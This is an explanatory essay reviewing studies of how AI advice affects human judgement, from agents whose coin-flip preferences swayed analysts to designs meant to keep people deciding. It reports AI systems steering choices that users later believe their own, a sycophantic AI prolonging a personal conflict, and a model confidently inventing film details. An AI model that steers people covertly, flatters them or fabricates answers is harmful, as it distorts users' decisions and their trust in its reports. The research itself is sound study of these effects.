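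On average, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. The agent's preference didn't decide all of those choices, because it was random and an analyst who ignored it would still match it half the time. If the preference decided a share f of all choices and half of the rest matched by chance, then f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72. Herdagdelen and colleagues report the same figure as a difference in popularity, with an option 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival.

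Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, reports that they changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. This is the most telling result in the trial, because these analysts weren't accepting a suggestion for lack of a view of their own.

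The agent's lean on the final recommendation had less effect. When it favoured extending the programme to every farm, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the programme. In the main analysis the effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), just short of the usual threshold for significance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article on the trial, notes that the p-value is 0.037 without adjustment for the analysts' characteristics, and that both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. Analysts were also 23 points more likely to recommend against their own numbers when the agent leaned that way, but with so few people this could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

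By that stage the analysts were comparing a result with a target, a 3–4% improvement in productivity, but the earlier choices had helped produce that result. Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs per hectare by 4%. Productivity then passes the target if it is measured per hectare, but misses it if measured per unit of cost, because the improvement is only about 1%. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four methods alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. So the agent may have influenced the recommendation mostly through the method, before anyone discussed what to recommend.

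### What the analysts thought had happened

Afterwards, most analysts accurately remembered what they had chosen. Among those who completed the final questionnaire, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who thought it had led. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

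The analysts were asked to justify their methods, and people doing that normally explain why a method suits the data, not who first suggested it, so it would be unfair to call this concealment. Still, the result weakens a common safeguard. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully reveal its influence. A reviewer reading the analysts' explanations would find competent reasons and would usually have no idea that a coin flip had selected them.

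The researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to make their influence measurable, so 86% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The figure may be much lower when an agent has no strong opinion or the analyst has a clearer one. The trial also covered only one task and 50 people. A human colleague arguing for an option picked by coin flip might have been just as persuasive, but the trial didn't test this.

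There was also some evidence of benefit. The 50 analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, and three of them made serious methodological errors. Another 11 analysts who worked without AI took 90 minutes, and six of them made serious errors. But the trial randomized only which way the agent leaned. Those 11 had chosen to work without one and had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented mistakes.

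### Whether accepting a good argument is a loss of judgement

TecnoAndroid points out that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. Both options were reasonable, the agent told the truth, and the analysts were free to disagree. If a colleague had changed their minds in the same way, most people would say the analysts had listened. Hanna, too, can accept blunt advice and still make the decision.

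People also seem to notice when an argument is poor. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the justification was bad. But checking the quality of an argument doesn't help much when each side has a good one. The coin flip shows that many of the analysts who accepted the case for measuring yield per hectare would have accepted the case for yield per unit of cost if they had heard that instead. They may have judged the argument they heard well, but they needed to hear both to decide which measure was better.

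Their trust in the agent could also have been reasonable and misplaced at once. Suppose an analyst gives her preferred method a 60% chance of being the better one, and the agent recommends the other. If she believes that agents pick the better method 80% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the other method from 40% to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73,

and she should switch. But a coin had picked the agent's side, so the fact that it recommended the method was no evidence at all. Only the content of its argument should have counted. She reasoned correctly from a false belief about her adviser, which Sharma and colleagues' definition would classify as distorted belief and not as surrendered judgement.

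Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". An analyst who considers two methods equally good loses nothing by going along with the agent, much as Hanna loses nothing by letting the assistant pick a removal firm. But indifference doesn't fully excuse going along here, because the choices together largely predicted whether the cooperative would keep its programme. It also doesn't explain why some people dropped a preference they had already stated.

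On balance, the trial shows a limited loss of judgement. Each analyst could probably defend each choice, but they lost influence over which defensible analysis they ended up with, and most didn't notice. A follow-up could test whether this happened because the agent argued for only one option or because analysts simply followed the agent. It would give some analysts the best case for both options. If their choices then matched their own earlier preferences, the one-sided argument was responsible, whereas if they still chose whatever the agent finally endorsed, they were following the agent.

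Models used in practice also have preferences. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes the researchers' warning that such preferences could affect important policies and research although nobody chose them. A human adviser's bias usually affects only that adviser's clients, but if thousands of teams use the same model, they may all make the same defensible choice and then cite one another's agreement as support.

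The stakes are more personal for Hanna. If taking the job and staying are on a par, there will always be a good argument for each, so an assistant that presents only one could make her decision as arbitrary as a coin toss. On Ruth Chang's account, she could still make the decision her own by committing to it. But that is more convincing if she has also heard the argument for the other option and could say what she is giving up.

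### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues studied questions that, unlike the analysts', have a single right answer, and gave people an AI that nearly always got it wrong. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer at any point. Such details rarely appear in online text, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, made up most of its answers.

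The five experiments had 3,132 participants. In the first, they could send each question to the model. In the next three, they could press a button to see one of three wrong answers the model had given earlier, which ruled out technical failures. In the fifth, the model's answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

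| Study | Participants | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The effect is very large and appears every time. It was just as strong when people saw the answer without asking for it, which is increasingly common because many search engines now put an AI summary above the results.

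When no money was at stake, people with the AI gave more answers but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% without it. So out of every 100 questions, the AI led people to miss at least 18 that they would otherwise have answered correctly. In Study 2, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, the average was 29.6 for people who couldn't use the AI and 75.9 for those who could.

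People don't usually respond to advice this way. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice, even when moving halfway would have been more accurate. Advice that conflicts with a person's hunch also normally lowers their confidence, but here it raised their confidence sharply.

### What money changed

The researchers preregistered a prediction that money would make people decline more often, but that access to the AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments. In Study 2, where the instructions mentioned the payment rule only once, money made little difference to how often people declined. In Studies 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder, money made people with the AI decline 6 points more often. Within the margin of error, this increase was no smaller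 than the one among people without the AI.

Money made people more careful with the AI. In Study 3, they asked for its answer 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. In Study 4, that share doubled from 7% to 14%, even though everyone saw the AI's answer. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people can still use their own judgement and that the AI mostly makes them less willing to. That seems right, but even with money at stake, people with the AI did much worse than people without it, who got 27% right in both studies.

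In Study 3, people without the AI answered 27% of the questions correctly, got 32% wrong and declined to answer 41%. Under the payment rule, they would lose about 3 cents on average over six questions. People with the AI answered 16% correctly, got 76% wrong and declined to answer 8%, so they would lose about 36 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. In Study 2, those who had the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that means a 73.5% chance of being right, each answer had an expected gain of 4.7 cents, so answering made sense to them. Their mistake was being so confident in a fluent reply to a question that should have made them wonder how a language model could know the answer.

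Whether this trust is a bad habit depends on how often the AI is right. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but often answered the others correctly. With an accurate assistant, fewer people would say "I don't know" partly because they would now know the answer. Nobody has yet tested how often people would say "I don't know" if the advice were usually correct, which is the case Hanna will meet most often. She would also find the assistant's mistakes harder to notice, because she would have less practice at doubting it.

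The experiments had other limits. All the questions were about films, the sums were small, and the researchers didn't record whether people who rejected the AI's answer looked elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why the effect should be specific to films. It could plausibly be weaker where people have a strong reason to be suspicious or a lot to lose. Hanna has several hundred pounds a month at stake, so if she reads in an automatic summary that the care allowance continues after a move, she might well ring the council to check. The experiments suggest that she is less likely to ring if the summary appears before she has noticed that she doesn't know the answer.

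### Following advice about one's own life

The evidence closest to a decision about a father, rather than about films or farms, comes from a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute. *Tailored to you* reports that after 20-minute conversations with an AI about matters such as health, careers and relationships, people said they had followed its advice. According to Sharma and colleagues, neither this trial nor a second one on sustained use of AI found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

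People's own reports of following advice are weaker evidence than the analysts' recorded choices, because someone who already meant to apply for a job may say she followed the advice to apply. The lack of a measured benefit is also hard to interpret. The advice may have been no better than what people would have done anyway, or a single decision may rarely affect a measure of general well-being. Neither explanation implies that the advice harmed them, but the result is evidence against the idea that people follow AI advice readily because it makes their lives noticeably better.

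Flattering advice can harm people besides the user. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people who had talked to a sycophantic AI about a conflict were less willing to repair the relationship. If Hanna and her brother quarrel about who should look after their father, an assistant that tells her she is right could prolong the quarrel, even if she is right.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that participants who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on emotional topics felt happier afterwards than those who wrote about the same topics in a journal. Because both groups put their worries into words, the comparison is a fair test of whether the chatbot's replies add any benefit. However, the study measured mood in the moment, and Claude's users also tended to approve of conversations that risked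 distorting their judgement. Hanna might sleep better on Tuesday night after talking to her assistant, which would be a real benefit after three weeks of being awake until four, but a happiness rating wouldn't show whether she would then decide more wisely.

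## Designs meant to keep people deciding, and what trials show

Developers can change when and how an assistant gives advice, as well as what it advises. Hanna's assistant could ask for her view before giving its own, reply with questions, or give the arguments for each option. Researchers have tested several such designs, mostly on tasks with a right answer so that they can count how often people follow bad advice.

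### Answering before the assistant does

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first, which they could then revise.

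| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

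Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. This drop seems to have cancelled most of the improvement on meals where the AI was wrong. Forcing may still be worthwhile where following a wrong answer is dangerous, for example if an assistant wrongly tells Hanna that two of her father's medicines are safe together.

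People can also abandon their first answer. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 participants made a diagnosis and then heard an AI voice confirm or contradict it. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. A humanlike voice made no detectable difference. Even when people kept their diagnosis, their confidence depended on whether the AI had agreed. Because all participants answered before hearing the AI, these figures don't show how much answering first protected them from its influence.

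Hanna can still use her first answer as a record. If she writes down on Tuesday that she leans towards going, and why, she can check on Friday whether she has changed her mind and look for the argument that changed it.

Answering first might also teach people to judge better alone, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 American adults practised checking ten health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, another saw the evidence first, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims without the AI.

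The study found no advantage from seeing the evidence first, and the estimate suggested a slight disadvantage (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). The two AI groups also differed in whether they committed to an initial judgement, how they could revise it and what feedback they saw, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. Because the AI was always right, participants couldn't practise catching its mistakes.

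### Giving a reason for accepting

Writing assistants often return a long list of suggestions that users can accept with one click instead of deciding on each one. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether having to give reasons makes people more careful. Students in a university data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed, for example by citing invented references. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason each time.

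The students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a better result than in the meal experiment, because the students rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. Deciding on each suggestion separately made little difference without the reasons: 31% of students who did this accepted all eight, compared with 32% in another group who could accept the whole list at once.

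Among students who did not accept everything, having to give reasons raised the median time from two minutes to almost five, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. Many of the reasons were superficial, such as "extra evidence always nice", and some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. The requirement clearly helped, but Tao and colleagues can't say whether it did so by making students think or in some other way.

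The students had also read the suggestions before writing their reasons, so they could borrow an argument instead of checking it. Some did repeat the benefits claimed in a suggestion, much as the analysts repeated their agents' arguments. If Hanna's assistant recommended the job before asking for her reasons, she might repeat its arguments too.

### Questions instead of answers

An assistant can also help by asking a question that draws attention to a weak point. If Hanna writes that two falls prove her father can't live alone, the assistant could ask whether both falls had the same cause. In an early study of this idea, cited in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Valdemar Danry and colleagues reported in 2023 that people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it gave causal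 explanations. But a 2026 paper that Danry co-wrote reports that dialogues with AI reduced people's belief in misinformation without building a lasting ability to recognise it.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants review plans and drafts that an AI had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

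People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and people who answered what-if questions accepted them most often. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for the tasks and participants' traits, looking for assumptions was associated with lower accuracy than getting no questions (odds ratio 0.45). If people without questions were right 60% of the time, those who looked for assumptions would be right about 40% of the time. This adjusted result conflicts with the raw one, which weakens the paper's conclusion that these questions reduce overreliance.

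Questions can also steer people. "How would you feel if he fell while you were away?" contains no recommendation, but asking it every evening would put the same pressure on Hanna as repeated reminders of the second fall.

### Both sides, and which way the assistant leans

The assistant could give Hanna the best case for taking the job and the best case for staying, without recommending either. This would address a central weakness in the analysts' trial, where a coin flip decided which option each agent argued for. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a related design on 628 people. The system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. Compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, this improved people's independent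 decisions without making their assisted ones less accurate.

Such explanations correct a likely misunderstanding, so they are most useful when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. If neither option is better, Hanna needs the full case for both. None of these trials gave people that, so their results support it only indirectly. Because the assistant would write both cases, it could unintentionally make one stronger. Independent readers could check for this by rating the two cases without knowing which option the assistant favours.

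Disclosing the assistant's lean would let Hanna judge how much weight to give its recommendation. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her father can manage alone, and the assistant tells her he can. If it says this in 90% of cases where it is true and 10% where it is false, she should raise her estimate to 90%. But if it leans towards reassurance, and says this in 60% of the false cases and still 90% of the true ones, she should raise it only to 60%. If the assistant with this lean says he can't manage, that is stronger evidence than its reassurance, and she should put the probability that he can't at 80%.

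The analysts never learned which way their agents leaned, so that trial can't show whether people would make this adjustment. The evidence on more general warnings is not encouraging. All of Tao's students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, and those who gave no reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. The note may have helped a little, but the trial had no group without it for comparison. In the meal experiment, some participants also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, but did not do significantly better than those who saw only its explanation. Both warnings were about mistakes, though, and people might respond differently to a warning about a specific lean.

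### Fifty-two engineers and a new library

People also need to be able to judge an assistant's work later, which may be harder if they learn less while using it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python library they didn't know. Some were randomly given an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

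Anthropic, which ran the trial, reports that engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The gap was largest for debugging, a skill people need to catch an assistant's mistakes. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked.

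| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
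| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |

Engineers who asked only conceptual questions scored about as well as those without AI and far better than those who delegated everything. They also fixed their own errors and took only two and a half minutes longer than the delegators.

But the engineers chose these styles themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the trial identifies the average causal effect of AI, but only describes the differences between styles. Curious or more capable engineers may ask more conceptual questions and also score better whichever style they use. The group that relied on AI for debugging took the longest and scored lowest, which could mean they were struggling from the start. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. A better test would randomly assign some engineers an assistant that answers conceptual questions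 but won't write code.

The quiz came right after the task, so it doesn't show whether the gap lasts. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, also cautions that nobody has shown that AI erodes skill formation across the population, and that results vary with how the AI interacts with people. Still, the trial is good evidence that people can complete a task with AI while understanding less of it. Hanna might not mind this for a form she fills in once, but she may have to deal with her father's care for years.

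### Training a coach to step back

A good coach gives less help as the learner improves. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI coach to do this by giving it a different reward from the learner's, because a learner may happily accept help that teaches nothing. In an assistance game, the two would share a reward. Here, the learner earns reward for doing the task well, with or without help. The coach's reward, called the value of independence, is how well the learner could be expected to do from then on without the coach's help.

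The coach helps by blending the learner's command with an expert program's:

command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command.

If the expert would turn at a rate of 10 and the learner chooses 2, the drone turns at 7.6 when λ is 0.7 and at 3.6 when λ is 0.2. The coach chooses λ from moment to moment, based on the learner's estimated skill and the drone's position.

Calculating the value of independence during training takes a lot of computation because it depends on what would happen without the coach. The researchers therefore rewarded the coach whenever a simulated learner's skill rose. They proved that this serves the original goal if, on average, more skilled learners do at least as well alone as less skilled ones. The simulated learners chose better actions more often as their skill grew. They could improve through both successes and failures, so the coach could learn that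 letting a learner fail is sometimes useful.

The researchers tested the coach on 33 people who steered a simulated racing drone through gates. Each person flew two test laps, practised for 15 laps (around 40 minutes) with one of three coaches, and then flew two more test laps.

| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the learner's independence | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |
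| Reduces help on a fixed schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2 (p = 0.027) |
| Changes the learner's commands as little as possible | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

People clearly improved with the new coach. The paper also claims significant gains over the other two coaches, but the direct comparisons, with 11 people per coach, had p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, so the differences could be due to chance. No group practised without a coach, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from coaching.

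This would be hard to apply to Hanna. Researchers can measure a pilot's skill by lap times, but no similar score exists for decisions about one's own life. A crash in a simulator also harms no one, but if an assistant let Hanna make a mistake on a benefits form so that she could learn from it, her father could lose his care allowance. Because the coach pursues a goal the learner may not share, Hanna should choose which skills she wants it to teach.

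### Protection that people dislike or skip

In the meal experiment, participants rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex than plain explanations. Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. However, average ratings of trust and preference did not differ significantly between the two kinds of design, so the evidence that people dislike the forcing designs is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

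People aren't always good judges of which design helps them. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues found the what-if questions more helpful, although on the raw figures people accepted flawed drafts most often after answering them. Buçinca and colleagues cite similar research on education, in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but did better with more demanding methods. An assistant trained mainly on users' ratings would probably learn to stop asking demanding questions.

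A required step can also become a routine. Even when Tao's students had to give a reason for every decision, 16% accepted all eight suggestions. Making the step optional avoids some irritation but may miss the people who need it most. A junior engineer with a deadline, for example, has a good reason to leave off the learning modes that Anthropic points to in Claude Code and ChatGPT. The benefits may also be uneven. In the meal experiment, only people who enjoy demanding thought gained significantly on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, but both they and the other participants gained on finding the right ingredient.

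People don't always dislike designs that keep them deciding. The drone pilots reported more satisfaction and less excessive interference with the coach trained to step back, and most programmers in the small trial of Empower preferred the assistant that left more decisions to them. Both designs interrupt people less, whereas forcing designs add a step. Rewarding people for accuracy doesn't make such steps unnecessary, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that wrong AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know" even when accuracy was rewarded. It therefore seems sensible to reserve the demanding steps for decisions with serious consequences and leave them out of smaller ones, such as Hanna's choice of a removal firm.

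### When a person improves the result

Keeping a person in the decision doesn't always make it more accurate. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined when combinations of humans and AI are useful. Answering that requires comparing the combination with both the person alone and the AI alone. Buçinca and colleagues noted in 2021 that in earlier experiments, people with AI typically did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In their own experiment, too, people found the right ingredient 42% of the time alone and 57% with the AI and a forcing design, while the AI alone found it 75% of the time.

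Whether a person helps depends on how often the AI is right and how well the person can tell when it isn't. The table illustrates this with figures from Tao's students. It shows the share of decisions that are correct, meaning that the student accepts a sound suggestion or rejects a flawed one. The first row uses the study's mix of sound and flawed suggestions. The second assumes that 90% of suggestions are sound and that students accept each kind at the same rate as in the study.

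| Share of suggestions that are sound | Accept everything | Decide on each one | Decide on each one and give a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 58% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 76% | 83% |

The students help a lot when many suggestions are flawed, especially if they give reasons, but when few are flawed they would make more correct decisions by accepting everything. On these figures, they stop helping once about 65% of suggestions are sound, or about 81% if they have to give reasons. In practice, people may become less suspicious as suggestions improve, which would both help and hurt the result, because they would keep more of the sound suggestions but also miss more flaws.

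The table counts every mistake equally, although accepting one invented reference may do more damage than missing several small improvements. It also treats a sound suggestion as right for every writer, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that its value depends on the writer's goals. People can therefore improve on even very accurate advice when they know their goals better than the AI does.

Hanna can use the comparison for questions such as whether the care allowance continues after a move. A reliable assistant may answer these better alone than with her corrections, unless she knows something it doesn't. The comparison doesn't help her decide whether to let the assistant make the decision about the job, because there may be no correct answer to score either of them against.
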